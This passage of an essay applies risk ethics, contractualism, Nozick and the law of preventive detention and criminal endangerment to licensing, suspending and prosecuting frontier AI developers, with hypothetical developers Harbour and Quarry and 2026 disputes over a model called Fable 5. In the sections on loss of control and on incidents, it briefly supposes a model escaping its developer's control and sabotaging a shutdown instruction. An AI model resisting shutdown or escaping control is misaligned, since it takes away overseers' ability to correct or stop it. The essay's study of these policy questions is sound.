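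But looking only at each person's risk can also hide the scale of a disaster. The table keeps the probability of disaster at 1 percent a year and varies the number of deaths, assuming a world population of 8 billion in which everyone is equally likely to be a victim.

| Deaths if the catastrophe happens | Each person's yearly risk | Compared with HSE's limit | Average deaths to be expected per year |
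|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 in 100 | 100 times the limit | 80 million |
| 80 million | 1 in 10,000 | At the limit | 800,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 800,000 | One eightieth of the limit | 10,000 |

In addition to its limit on individual risk, HSE proposes treating the risk from an industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Every row of the table exceeds that by a factor of 50. HSE based the site limit on the installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and warns that it may not suit very different kinds of risk.

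HSE says the individual limit rarely decides a case, because most British industries keep risks well below it and public concern often matters more. It is also not a legal limit on AI. Still, HSE says it will consider banning an activity when the risk is very high and no control measure seems likely to work. British regulations banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967, partly because exposure was so hard to control.

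### Comparing people one at a time

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They usually compare individuals' objections one by one, so many small objections cannot add up to outweigh a large one. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) applies this approach to risk and defends ex ante contractualism. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines this as the view that people should follow principles that satisfy the strongest individual claim, where a person's claim depends on how good or bad their prospects are under the policy before the outcome is known.

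Most people have a strong objection to the 1 percent project because it is a bad prospect for them. But suppose the project would give a woman with a few months to live a 5 percent chance of a cure. She would gain much more than any healthy person would lose. If only the strongest single claim counts, hers prevails and the developer may continue, even though the project can be expected to kill 80 million people. Few people would accept this, and it shows that refusing to add up claims can help a developer as well as hurt it.

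Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the view has consequences contractualists could not accept, though its abstract does not discuss AI. It recommends judging principles ex post, by the harms people actually suffer. On that test, the person whom a catastrophe kills and the woman who dies without a cure have roughly equal complaints. T. M. Scanlon, who developed contractualism, allowed numbers to break such ties, which here favors the billions. But ex post contractualists have to explain why people may drive, since some pedestrian will actually die.

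### Nozick on bans and compensation

Even Nozick, who believed in very strong rights to liberty and property, was willing to forbid some risky acts. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked why a society should ban any act that violates people's boundaries instead of allowing it and requiring compensation. One reason is fear. People would dread an assault even if they knew that the attacker would pay them afterwards. Another is that if victims receive just enough to make up for their losses, the violator keeps the whole gain from a deal the victims never agreed to.

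But Nozick did not want to ban every risky act, because that would leave people with very little freedom. In his example, other people may forbid an epileptic to drive for their own safety, even though he might never have had an accident. But driving is a normal and important part of life, and losing it puts him at a serious disadvantage compared with others. Those who gain security from the ban therefore have to compensate him for that disadvantage, for example by helping with the cost of taxis. Nozick called this the principle of compensation. It does not apply to someone who is forbidden to play Russian roulette on strangers, since that is not a normal or important part of life.

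He used the principle to justify a minimal state. If the state forbids people to enforce their own rights because their methods might punish the innocent, it must compensate those people by protecting them.

A frontier developer stopped under a licensing law would probably be owed no compensation under Nozick's principle. Only a few companies train frontier models, so it is not an activity that people generally engage in, and a company that has to sell weaker models is not badly off compared with other companies. Losing an expected profit of billions is not in itself a disadvantage in his sense. A small software firm might have a stronger claim if the law were broad enough to stop ordinary programming. Users might also have a stronger claim. When Commerce forbade foreigners to use Fable 5 in June, it took a common activity away from many harmless people for the sake of others' security, but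 most of them could switch to a different model, which would leave little to compensate.

Critics might say this is too harsh on developers who invested in good faith under the old rules. Fairness could require notice, a period of adjustment, or even payment when a government stops a model it had earlier approved. Developers' reliance on the state's word is a reason to protect them, but it doesn't show that they had a right to impose the risk.

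Nozick returned to prevention in chapter 6, where he considered the view that the state may not forbid an act, such as buying a kitchen knife, that would be harmless unless the person later made a separate decision to do wrong. The exception is an act that is already part of a plan to do wrong. This view would protect people from being restrained based only on a guess about their future choices. Nozick also thought that a community that restrains people merely because they are likely to be dangerous must compensate them for the disadvantage, which might mean keeping them in comfortable surroundings. This makes such restraint expensive, which gives the community a reason to use it on few people.

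The view about later decisions affects misuse and loss of control differently. A model that helps a terrorist does harm only after he decides to use it for that. This resembles the knife example, except that the later decision is not the developer's. If the model escapes control, no such decision comes between release and harm, so restraint is easier to justify. Even in the case of misuse, Nozick would not excuse the developer just because the terrorist is responsible. In the same chapter he rejected the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity, with less left for others when one person has more.

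### What developers can reply

The most obvious reply is that the 1 percent is invented. If the real chance were one in a billion, each person's risk would be far below HSE's limit and large benefits could easily justify it. Steuwer argues in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* that a person's complaint should depend on the objective risk, not on an estimate made from limited evidence. A developer could say that regulators have only such estimates, but the same is true of developers. Hansson points out that experts can be wrong, and that for everyone else this possibility may be a large part of the danger. Uncertainty therefore doesn't entitle a developer to treat the risk as zero, but this doesn't settle how good the evidence must be before the state intervenes.

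Developers' own statements make it hard for them to claim that the risk is negligible. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, but according to Common Dreams, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25 percent. Common Dreams also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's draft prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

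Amodei's figure includes very bad outcomes other than extinction, has no time limit in that account, and concerns AI in general, so it cannot simply replace the 1 percent in the example. But suppose that only one twenty-fifth of it were the chance that everyone dies, spread evenly over twenty years. Each person's risk would then be 1 in 2,000 per year, still five times HSE's limit. A developer who believes Amodei's figure about its industry therefore needs a better defence than that the numbers are uncertain.

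A better defence is that people who are not developers would also lose a great deal from restraint. Patients may die waiting for treatments that AI would have found, and they did not agree to the delay either. The strength of this defence depends heavily on the size of the risk. Suppose, most generously to both sides, that stopping for a year would remove a 1 percent risk of catastrophe but delay a cure for every cause of death by a year. The delay would lower the average person's chance of surviving that year by a little under 1 percentage point, slightly less than the risk it removes, so the average person should want it. An 85-year-old should not, because the cures would be worth far more to them. If the risk were 0.1 percent, nearly everyone but the young and healthy would be better off without the delay. The case for a delay would be weaker still if it only postponed the danger.

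Developers can also argue that if they stop, somebody less careful will build the same thing. Common Dreams answers that this is a collective-action problem, which laws, treaties and inspections can solve, as they did for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. That hope is reasonable, but a US licence does not bind a company in China.

The reply that a rival would impose the same risk anyway has different force for a developer and a government. A developer cannot justify imposing a dangerous risk that way, any more than a thief can justify a theft by saying someone else would have committed it. The developer might justify the risk by showing that its own participation makes everyone safer, but every developer can claim this, so someone else would have to check. A government has to consider what a ban would do. If stopping careful companies at home let reckless ones abroad take the lead, each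 citizen could be in greater danger, and the people whose rights the ban was meant to protect would have good reason to oppose it.

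## What justifies detaining dangerous people, and does it justify restraining AI companies?

Preventive detention is among the harshest restraints a state can impose on people for what they might do. American courts have allowed several kinds of it, so philosophers and judges have had to explain what could justify it. Klein and Wittes (2011), in *Preventive Detention in American Theory and Practice*, remarked that public and academic debate nonetheless treats it as an "article of faith" that such detention runs counter to American values and law.

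If a reason justifies locking up a person who has committed no crime, it should also justify the much milder step of withholding a licence from a company, provided the reason applies to companies and their models. Some of the reasons given for detention do not apply to them.

### The insult to a responsible person

A sane adult who is thinking about committing a crime can still decide against it, and detention takes that decision away from him. Douglas, in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, uses a phrase from the criminologist Andrew von Hirsch to express the objection that the state is then handling people like "beasts in a circus".

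Even if officials could predict crimes perfectly, preventive detention would still insult the people detained, because they are able to understand why the crime would be wrong. Christopher Slobogin's *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* accordingly lists dehumanisation and unreliable prediction as separate objections. It also lists the objections that preventive detention is disguised punishment and that it violates the principle of legality, which roughly requires the state to act against people only under clear rules announced beforehand.

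Duff (2013), in *Pre-Trial Detention and the Presumption of Innocence*, raises the same objection to jailing defendants before trial. In *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?* (2013), he argues that both the state and fellow citizens owe people the trust on which the presumption of innocence rests.

### Quarantine

Health officials may confine a traveller who carries a deadly infection, even though he has done nothing wrong, and few people object. Schoeman (1981), in *On Incapacitating the Dangerous*, compared this with civil preventive detention, which is detention outside the criminal law. If the state had a valid standard for measuring how dangerous people are, it could reassess detainees often and release them as soon as the threat passed. They would also avoid the stigma of a criminal conviction. Schoeman thought such a system would raise the same questions about moral autonomy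 as quarantine does, but he did not recommend it because of the practical and legal problems.

An obvious reply is that the infected traveller will probably infect people whatever he decides, whereas a would-be criminal is dangerous only because of what he may choose to do. Confining the traveller therefore implies nothing about his character.

Douglas doubts that this difference always makes detention worse. He accepts that quarantine is not disrespectful and looks for a rule of respect that would forbid all preventive detention without also forbidding harmless practices. A rule against treating people like animals fails, because the barrier down the middle of a motorway restrains drivers as it would dangerous animals, and nobody feels insulted by it. A rule against predicting that people will behave badly fails too. If the very rich evade more tax than others, a tax office may watch them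 more closely without disrespecting them.

Watching someone's tax return burdens him only slightly, though, while detention takes almost everything from him. Douglas replies that if disrespect lies in the judgment behind an act, the severity of the act should make no difference. This is consistent with his own account of disrespect, but other accounts are possible. Imposing a terrible burden on someone because of a prediction seems to show less regard for him than imposing a trivial burden for the same reason.

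He concludes that preventive detention isn't always worse than quarantine, though it may usually be. It can be worse, for instance, when officials rely on facts a person isn't responsible for, such as age or sex, instead of past conduct or declared plans. If the two practices are alike, detention might also have to meet the standards people expect of quarantine. In quarantine, officials normally have to choose the least intrusive measure that works and treat the disease, and some writers think they should also compensate the person.

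### Liability through a culpable first step

Ferzan (2011) argues in *Beyond Crime and Commitment* that the state can punish responsible people who commit crimes and confine those who are mentally ill, but can do little about a responsible person who is dangerous and has not yet committed a crime. Legislatures have responded by making early preparation a crime, even when it deserves little or no punishment. Ferzan would instead use the principles of self-defence.

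Ferzan (2014), in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, explains the idea with two cases. In one, a man points a gun at somebody and announces that he will kill him. The victim may shoot first, and the gunman cannot complain that he might have missed or changed his mind. He gave up his right not to be stopped when he threatened the victim, which Ferzan calls becoming liable to defensive force. In the other, somebody pushes a fat man down a well towards a man trapped at the bottom, who will die unless he destroys the falling man with a ray gun. The falling man has done nothing to forfeit his rights. If the trapped man may kill him, it is because nobody can fairly ask the trapped man to put another's life before his own.

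Ferzan argues that the state may restrain people who, like the gunman, have no excuse and have acted on an intention to cause harm or a willingness to take an unjustified risk of it. A prediction without such an act is not enough, however reliable it is. A fact-finder would have to establish that the person had that state of mind, acted on it and still planned to commit the crime. Officials could then supervise him in ways designed to prevent that particular crime, with reviews at set times, and would have to stop once he gave up the plan. They could limit where he worked, what he owned or whom he met, as Britain once did with control orders against terrorism suspects.

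Alexander and Ferzan (2012), in *Danger*, defend such restrictions of liberty in general as an alternative to stretching the criminal law. The argument is most convincing when an attacker has already drawn a gun. A man who has bought chemicals for a bomb he means to build next year has much longer to reconsider, and Ferzan concedes that the state, unlike a victim, may have time to wait. The regular reviews she proposes answer part of this worry.

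The criminal law scholar Andrew Ashworth makes a different objection, that governments use civil orders like these to avoid the presumption of innocence. Ferzan replies that criminal courts have never been the only place to judge wrongdoing, since American prosecutors sometimes leave a securities fraud to the civil regulator. She still tentatively favours the criminal standard of proof for her scheme.

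### Trust that a crime forfeits

Another approach allows preventive detention only after a conviction. In *A punitive precondition for preventive detention* (2011), Walen argues that someone who commits a very serious crime, or a string of serious ones, no longer deserves the presumption that he will obey the law. As part of his punishment, he loses his immunity to long-term preventive detention for a time. If that period outlasts his prison term, the state may keep holding him until the period ends.

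Duff, by contrast, holds that a version of the presumption applies again after an offender has served his sentence and returned to civic life. Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, in their book *Preventive Justice*, come closer to Walen. They start from the state's duties to protect people from harm and to treat them as responsible moral agents, and they allow coercion only as a last resort. In their view, everyone has a right to be presumed harmless, and the state may detain a person as dangerous only if he has forfeited that right by committing a serious violent crime. They also want procedures that match the severity of the restraint.

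None of this allows the state to detain a person who has no record, but Walen (2011), in *Unified Theory of Detention*, makes an exception. He says the state may detain people long-term if it cannot adequately police them or hold them to account. Prisoners of war are his main example, because a released soldier could fight again and no police force could stop him or make him answer for it. Walen does not extend the exception to a suspected terrorist merely because officials think him more dangerous than other people facing similar charges.

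### Dangerousness punished under another name

The criminal law scholar Paul Robinson thinks much preventive detention already happens inside the criminal justice system, where few people call it that. American "three strikes" laws, for example, can give a repeat offender a life sentence that he does not deserve for his latest crime. In *Incapacitation of the Dangerous*, Robinson argues that disguising prevention as justice is unfair to the defendant and damages the system's moral credibility with the public, which makes it worse at controlling crime. It also makes for poor prevention, because a sentence fixed at conviction cannot change as the prisoner becomes more or less dangerous. Robinson would have criminal courts punish people as they deserve and a separate, openly preventive system deal with future danger.

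Commerce similarly disguised a restraint in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, when officials used a law about foreign sales to take a model out of use. A statute that openly authorised emergency restraint would at least let a court ask whether there was an emergency.

In *A Consequentialist Framework for Prevention* (2022), Mayson argues that good enough consequences can justify preventive coercion by themselves, without guilt or mental illness. She adds that weighing those consequences openly might protect liberty and equality better than the present "mad or bad" approach. One reason to agree is that courts may look less closely at a restraint once the state has classed the person as mad or bad. But if only consequences count, the state could detain a blameless person whenever doing so was useful enough.

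### How courts separate regulation from punishment

In the United States, the state must give a person the protections of a criminal trial before punishing him, and it may not punish him twice for the same offence. If a court classes a measure as regulation rather than punishment, he has fewer protections. Four Supreme Court decisions show how judges have drawn this line.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a mother asked a court to commit her son indefinitely to a state mental hospital. He argued that Texas had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the state was not trying to punish him and because psychiatric diagnosis is seldom certain enough to meet that standard. But it also rejected the ordinary civil standard, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. The Court reasoned that someone who could lose his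 freedom should not share the risk of error equally with the state, so it required "clear and convincing" evidence.

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), a federal court had jailed the alleged boss of the Genovese crime family before his trial because it thought no bail conditions could keep the public safe. The Supreme Court upheld the law allowing this by six votes to three. It found that Congress had meant to prevent danger, not to punish, and that the detention was not excessive for that purpose. The law covered only serious charges, limited how long detention could last, and gave the defendant a prompt hearing with a lawyer, at which the government had to present clear and convincing evidence. The Court called detention without trial a "carefully limited exception". According to *Detention by Any Other Name* (2020), almost half the states still keep the broad right to bail that the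 colonies wrote into their constitutions, and the others strictly limit detention before trial.

The Court found such a limit in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992). A court had found Terry Foucha not guilty of burglary and a firearms offence by reason of insanity, and Louisiana sent him to a psychiatric hospital. Doctors later reported that he was no longer mentally ill, but the state kept him because he could not prove that he was not dangerous. The Court held, by five votes to four, that possible danger alone did not justify confining a sane man whom the state had not convicted. According to Prison Legal News, the decision put freedom from bodily restraint first among the liberties that the Constitution protects from arbitrary government action.

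Five years later, in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Court let Kansas confine Leroy Hendricks, who had served his sentence for molesting children and admitted that he could not control the urge. The Kansas law required proof beyond reasonable doubt that he had a "mental abnormality" that made him likely to offend again. Five judges held that the confinement was civil, so it was not a second punishment. They compared it with confining people who have an untreatable, highly contagious disease. The four dissenters pointed out that Kansas had offered Hendricks no treatment until his prison term was over, which suggested to them that the real aim was to keep him locked up.

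In these decisions, the Court partly accepts the objection from respect. It lets the state confine someone for a limited time before trial, or because an illness weakens his self-control, but not simply because he may choose to do harm. *Hendricks* also shows how broad the exception for illness can be, since a vague term such as "mental abnormality" can fit many criminals.

British judges reviewed a similar power in the 2004 Belmarsh case, named after the London prison that held some of the detainees. A law passed after the 11 September 2001 attacks let the Home Secretary detain foreigners he suspected of terrorism but could not deport, without charge or time limit. FindLaw explains that he needed only a "reasonable belief" that a man threatened national security and a "suspicion" that he was an international terrorist, although reasonable belief would normally justify only an arrest. The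 House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by eight to one that the power was disproportionate and discriminatory. Some British citizens posed the same threat and remained free, while a foreign detainee could leave if another country would take him. The ruling did not free the men, since British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Parliament replaced the power with control orders the following year.

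The American cases would do little to help companies. *Foucha* protects people from physical restraint, and courts usually defer to legislatures on restraints of trade. A suspension under the FRONTIER Act would probably count as regulation rather than punishment under *Salerno*, because it would aim to avert a catastrophe and would expire unless renewed. The Belmarsh ruling is not binding in America, but its reasoning casts doubt on the June letter, which treated people differently by nationality, as the detention law in that case did.

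### When the danger is the model

If officials fear that a model will escape its developer's control, they are predicting what a machine will do. The objection that preventive restraint disrespects a person's free choice therefore mostly doesn't apply, and quarantine is the closest parallel.

Douglas notes that health officials distinguish isolation, for people who are infected, from quarantine, for people who may be. Ordering a company to switch off a model that has already shown a dangerous ability is like isolation. Pre-approval is like quarantine, because it holds back every model of a certain kind until somebody has checked it. Douglas describes quarantines that confine everyone in an area where a disease is spreading, including people who have had no close contact with the sick, and observes that the expected benefit of confining any one of them is very small. A compute threshold similarly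 catches many harmless models. Holding them back is easier to justify if the check is quick or the possible harm is severe.

The rules of quarantine carry over fairly well. Officials who doubt a model's safety could limit it to a few users, or cut off its access to other computers, before ordering a full shutdown. The order would end once the company had fixed the model. Events in June roughly followed this course, although Commerce's letter had set no condition for release.

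Developers have a weaker complaint than patients in one respect, because they build their models on purpose and hope to profit from them, whereas patients did not make the virus they carry. They have a stronger complaint in another, because health officials know from earlier patients what a disease does, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Schoeman's analogy depended on having a valid standard for measuring danger, and it is doubtful that one exists for loss of control.

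Walen's exception gives some further support for acting early. Normally the state can police an AI company and punish it afterwards, which on his principle is a reason not to restrain it in advance. But the state could do neither after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. Walen wrote about confining human beings, so applying his exception to companies extends his argument, but it fits his reason for the exception, which was that the state could not enforce the law later.

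### When the danger is a stranger's crime

Human choice matters again when the feared harm is misuse. An official who blocks a model because someone might use it to make a weapon is predicting a crime by an unidentified person. The theories of detention fit this case badly because the developer is not the source of the danger. They explain when the state may restrain someone who is, such as the gunman, the convict or the infected traveller.

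The unknown strangers have little reason to complain of disrespect. The official has not accused or singled out any of them, and the restraint works much like the motorway barrier, which stops careful and reckless drivers alike. The developer has a stronger complaint, because it loses business due to other people's vices. A pharmacist who is barred from selling morphine on demand can make the same complaint, and the usual answer is that the rule does not blame him. How much business he should have to lose because of other people's vices is a question of fairness, and theories of detention offer little help with it.

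The developer may sometimes be culpable itself. Ferzan counts a willingness to take an unjustified risk as culpable, even without any wish to do harm. If a company's own tests show that a model would help an untrained person make a deadly virus, and the company prepares to publish the weights anyway, it knows about the risk and has begun to act. It therefore cannot object that perhaps nobody would have misused the model. A company that tests carefully, finds nothing and turns out to be wrong is more like the man falling down the well. The state may still stop the release, because strangers should not have to risk their lives so that a model can launch on time, but it would have no ground for treating that company as a wrongdoer.

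But this argument depends on whether the risk is unjustified, and developers and officials usually disagree about that. Ferzan's theory can show that a developer who knew of a grave risk has no grievance about being restrained, but not how large the risk was. An honest developer who made a reasonable estimate would not be culpable, even if officials later proved the estimate wrong.

### After an incident

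An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would come after a model had already done something, such as sabotaging an instruction to shut down. The company did not do this itself, and if it promptly reports the incident and restricts the model, it has done nothing culpable. The culpable first step would be to learn of the incident and carry on as before. Judges in England and America long applied a similar rule to animals, under which the keeper of a dog had to pay for its bites if he had known it was vicious. A first order against a cooperative company is therefore better understood as isolating the model, and stronger measures against a company that ignores the warning are easier to defend on Ferzan's ground.

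The dispute of June 2026 depended on whether the flaw in Fable 5 was serious, because refusing to fix it or withdraw Fable 5 would have been a culpable step only if it was. Ferzan would have a fact-finder decide that question, and none did. The government could reply that a person defending himself cannot wait for a court either. That is a fair defence of an order lasting a few days, but it weakens the longer the order continues.

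Walen's view would matter more for a company with a criminal record. A court that convicted a developer of hiding incidents could, as part of the sentence, remove the presumption that the developer reports honestly. The company might then need approval for each release for some years, while its competitors would not. This reasoning would justify special restraints on convicted developers, but not a licence that every developer needs from the start.

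### Does a company have any dignity to offend?

A company can deliberate, make plans and commit crimes, so it is in some sense an agent that the state can hold responsible. But it has no life of its own to lead, and American courts treat it differently from a person. They protect its property and its right to a fair hearing, but deny it the privilege against self-incrimination, which they reserve for human beings.

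Officials can damage a company's reputation without any finding against it. As Ferzan recounts, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Allenet de Ribemont v. France* (1995) that senior police officers had breached the presumption of innocence by telling the press, before any trial, that a man was an accomplice to murder. An official who publicly accused Anthropic of "recklessness" did something comparable, though no prosecutor had charged the company with a crime. The restriction did not require anyone to blame Anthropic, just as a quarantine officer doesn't need to call a traveller reckless.

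The people behind a company have stronger claims, and restraints affect them in different ways. Shareholders lose money, which matters, but nobody has made a judgment about them. Engineers may lose months of work. Until Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, the June letter also treated each of them as a possible leak because of their nationality, which most people do not choose. Douglas counts that sort of prediction as unfair.

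An order against a model takes a tool away from its users. A programmer in Toronto who could not open Fable 5 for 18 days had a real complaint about that loss and a smaller one about being shut out as a foreigner. Most orders would affect users of every nationality, leaving only the first complaint. The total loss can be very large when it falls on millions of people, but officials can weigh it against the danger in the way Mayson recommends. Her approach is controversial because it would let the state detain blameless people, but that objection has much less force when the state is holding back a product.

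Independent researchers who train or publish models are human beings with the full claim to respect, and a bill that covers anyone who builds a large system, like that of Sanders and Casar, would cover them too. A general rule against training such systems without permission does not single out a researcher, and it leaves him free to do everything else. But if officials barred one named person from the field because of what they thought he might build, the ban would be close to one of Britain's control orders, and the state would need to show that he had taken a culpable step or had lost the public's trust by an earlier crime.

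## Can it be a crime to build a dangerous AI model that has harmed no one?

A licensing requirement has little effect unless the state can penalise people who act without a licence. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the state could fine them, close their company or send them to prison. Prison needs the strongest justification, because it takes away a person's liberty and the conviction publicly declares that they did wrong.

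Suppose two companies, Harbour and Quarry, each train a model. Harbour trains its model without a licence, using three times the 10^25 operations at which the bill's pause begins. It guards the weights closely, tests the model throughout training, keeps it off the internet and never releases it. Quarry trains its model lawfully. Its own tests show that the model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, but Quarry publishes the weights anyway. A year later, nobody has used either model to hurt anyone.

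### The harm principle

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. This harm principle does not necessarily protect either company, because it concerns the purpose of a law, and a law can aim to prevent harm by forbidding acts that only sometimes lead to it. Mill himself discussed the sale of poisons, which have innocent uses as well as criminal ones. He rejected a rule that buyers must always get a doctor's certificate, which would have been something like a licence, because it would make lawful purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. But he accepted that sellers could be required to record the buyer's name and purpose.

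The philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out the principle in more detail in *Harm to Others* (1984). He counted a setback to someone's interests as harm only if it also wronged that person. He proposed that the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be before the state may forbid the conduct that risks it. He also held that more valuable conduct justifies greater risks, which helps AI developers' case.

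The rule for grave harms is the main philosophical support for criminalising dangerous AI work before a disaster. But a legislature that relied on it alone could justify almost any ban by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Feinberg considered preventing harm a good but not conclusive reason for a criminal law, and asked whether another measure would work as well without greater drawbacks.

### Offences that need no victim

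Criminal law already includes several kinds of offence that a person can commit without hurting anyone, the most familiar being attempt. Someone who shoots at a neighbour and misses can be guilty of attempted murder, but prosecutors usually have to prove that he meant to kill. Duff argued in *Criminal Attempts* (1996) that the law should generally wait until a person is engaged in committing the crime, because people who can be held responsible for their choices should have a chance to change their minds.

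Some offences apply earlier if the person has a criminal purpose. In *Crimes of Ulterior Intent* (1996), the criminal lawyer Jeremy Horder examined crimes that consist of doing one thing in order to do another, such as entering a building to steal. Someone who trained a model in order to make a nerve agent would fit this pattern, and few people would object to imprisoning him, but Harbour and Quarry have no such purpose.

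A person can be guilty of endangerment without intending harm. The Model Penal Code, a draft that many American states have drawn on, makes it an offence to recklessly do something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. Someone is reckless if he knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it. This describes Quarry fairly well, but the Code classes the offence as a misdemeanour, and the maximum sentence of about a year in prison seems light for conduct that could kill thousands.

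Possession offences can apply to people who do not know what they have. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), two men in England had an electric stun device that they believed was a torch. The Court of Appeal upheld their convictions because the offence did not require them to know that it was a weapon. A similar offence of possessing dangerous model weights could apply to someone who downloaded a file without knowing what the model could do.

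Harbour's offence would be breaching a licence requirement. Lawyers call such crimes abstract endangerment, because the law forbids a kind of conduct that tends to be dangerous and the prosecutor does not have to show that it was dangerous in the particular case. Driving without a licence is a common example.

According to Sanders and Casar, the bill's penalties would also cover anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its pauses and prohibitions. Training a model is already several steps away from a disaster, and attempting to train one is even further away. A company that had ordered chips and hired engineers might not know whether that already counted as an attempt.

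### Is exposure to a risk already a harm?

Some philosophers would say that Quarry has already harmed people. In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), Claire Finkelstein argued that people exposed to a serious risk are immediately worse off, even if they are never injured, because a good chance of avoiding injury is part of their welfare. On her view, if two workers breathe asbestos and only one falls ill, both have been harmed.

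Stephen Perry, a philosopher of tort law, disagrees. On one common understanding, a probability is how often something happens in a group of similar cases, so it depends on which group is used. The healthy worker belongs to the group of people who breathed asbestos, but also to narrower groups, perhaps including people whose lungs resist it. Perry doubts that belonging to a group with a high rate of illness in itself makes her worse off. The problem he raises is greater for AI, because there is no group of past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

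Whether a risk is itself a harm matters more to how severely the state should punish than to whether it may act. Feinberg's principle lets lawmakers prevent risks either way. But if Finkelstein is right, Quarry has already harmed millions of people and cannot use its luck to argue for a lighter punishment. Either view favours Harbour, because a closely guarded model exposes people to very little risk.

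### Husak's conditions

In *Overcriminalization* (2008), the legal philosopher Douglas Husak argues that American legislatures create far too many crimes, and he proposes conditions for any offence meant to reduce a risk. The risk must be substantial, and the ban must reduce it. The state must also be entitled to punish someone who caused the feared harm directly and on purpose, and the defendant must be culpable with regard to that harm, not merely for breaking the rule.

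Quarry would meet these conditions if its tests were sound. Its executives knew that the model could help someone make a virus, and killing people with a virus is already a crime. A ban on such releases would probably reduce the risk, because nobody can recall published weights. Quarry could argue that the same instructions were available elsewhere. If so, its release would have added little danger, so a court would have to compare the model with what people could already find.

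The case for prosecuting Harbour is much weaker. Companies have trained dozens of models above 10^25 operations without a catastrophe, so the risk from crossing that threshold may not be substantial. A supporter of the ban would reply that the safety of past models is poor evidence about more capable ones. But even if such training is substantially risky in general, Harbour's staff took every precaution against a disaster, so they are not culpable for that risk.

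It is also uncertain whether the ban would reduce the risk, since careless companies could carry on abroad. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but American prosecutors could charge people long before other countries joined it.

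### Is it wrong to ignore a licence if nobody is in danger?

Duff offers a reason to punish Harbour that does not depend on Harbour being dangerous. In *Answering for Crime* (2007), he considers safe drivers who break rules such as speed limits. A driver may be right that he can handle a higher speed, but the limit exists partly because people judge their own skill poorly. When he exempts himself, he claims a privilege he would not trust others with, and Duff thinks this arrogance towards fellow citizens can be wrong even on an empty road.

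This fits Harbour better than it fits the driver. A good driver's neighbours can see how he drives, but only Harbour knows how well it guards its model. A reckless company would describe its precautions in the same words. Because Harbour avoided the licensing office, everyone else has to take its word about a danger that could harm them.

Husak doubts that arguments of this kind can justify most offences of pure rule-breaking. In any case, arrogance is a fairly small wrong. Most people would want a skilled pilot who flew without a licence to be fined, or perhaps jailed briefly if he kept doing it, and would be shocked if he went to prison for 20 years.

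The argument also depends on Harbour having been able to apply for a licence, which it could not do during the bill's pause because nobody would be issuing them. Harbour would still be setting its own judgment above a democratic decision, and that counts somewhat against it. But if a president prolonged the pause by leaving the new department unstaffed, a company that eventually lost patience would look less arrogant than one that never bothered to apply.

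### Harm through a stranger's choice

Publishing a dangerous model usually leads to harm only if someone else decides to misuse it. In *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), the legal philosophers A. P. Simester and Andrew von Hirsch ask when it is fair to blame one person for what another freely chooses to do. Von Hirsch had earlier discussed the argument that begging should be banned because it makes a street look neglected and so attracts robbers. Even if this were true, punishing a beggar for the robbers' crimes would treat him as responsible for people he neither helped nor encouraged.

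Simester and von Hirsch think the first person may be responsible for the later wrong if he has in some way endorsed or underwritten it, for instance by encouraging it or knowingly assisting it. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a customer who has just threatened his wife is in a very different position from one who sells knives to the public.

Quarry falls between the two shopkeepers. It does not know who will misuse the model and does not want anyone to. But a knife has many uses, while working instructions for a dangerous virus have very few legitimate ones outside specialist laboratories. If Quarry could have removed the model's ability to give such instructions before release and chose not to, it is fair to say it supplied the means of the crime. If that ability could not be separated from the model's general skill in biology, the case for blame is weaker, and the company's care in limiting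 access would matter more.

These limits on blame do not protect a developer whose model escapes control, because no stranger's choice is involved.

An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. After a disaster, Quarry would probably lose this protection because it ignored its own tests, while Harbour could keep it by publishing its documents. The bill would not punish anyone for creating a risk, but it uses recklessness as its threshold for fault, much as Husak's condition on culpability suggests.

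### The 20-year prison terms

The prison terms in the Sanders and Casar bill are maximums. Tom's Guide reports that the 20-year maximum would apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who "recklessly" violate the law.

That requirement makes the bill fairer than the English stun-gun offence. But a person can be reckless about breaking a rule without being reckless about killing anyone. Harbour's chief executive knows the company has crossed the compute threshold, and that knowledge would probably be enough to convict her, however carefully she guarded the model. Husak's condition would require prosecutors to prove she also ignored a serious danger.

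The United States Supreme Court took a smaller step in this direction in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Harold Staples owned a rifle that could fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun, but he said he did not know it could. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the rifle could fire automatically, partly because the offence carried up to ten years in prison. The ruling protects people who are mistaken about the facts, but it would not help Harbour's chief executive, who knows what she is training.

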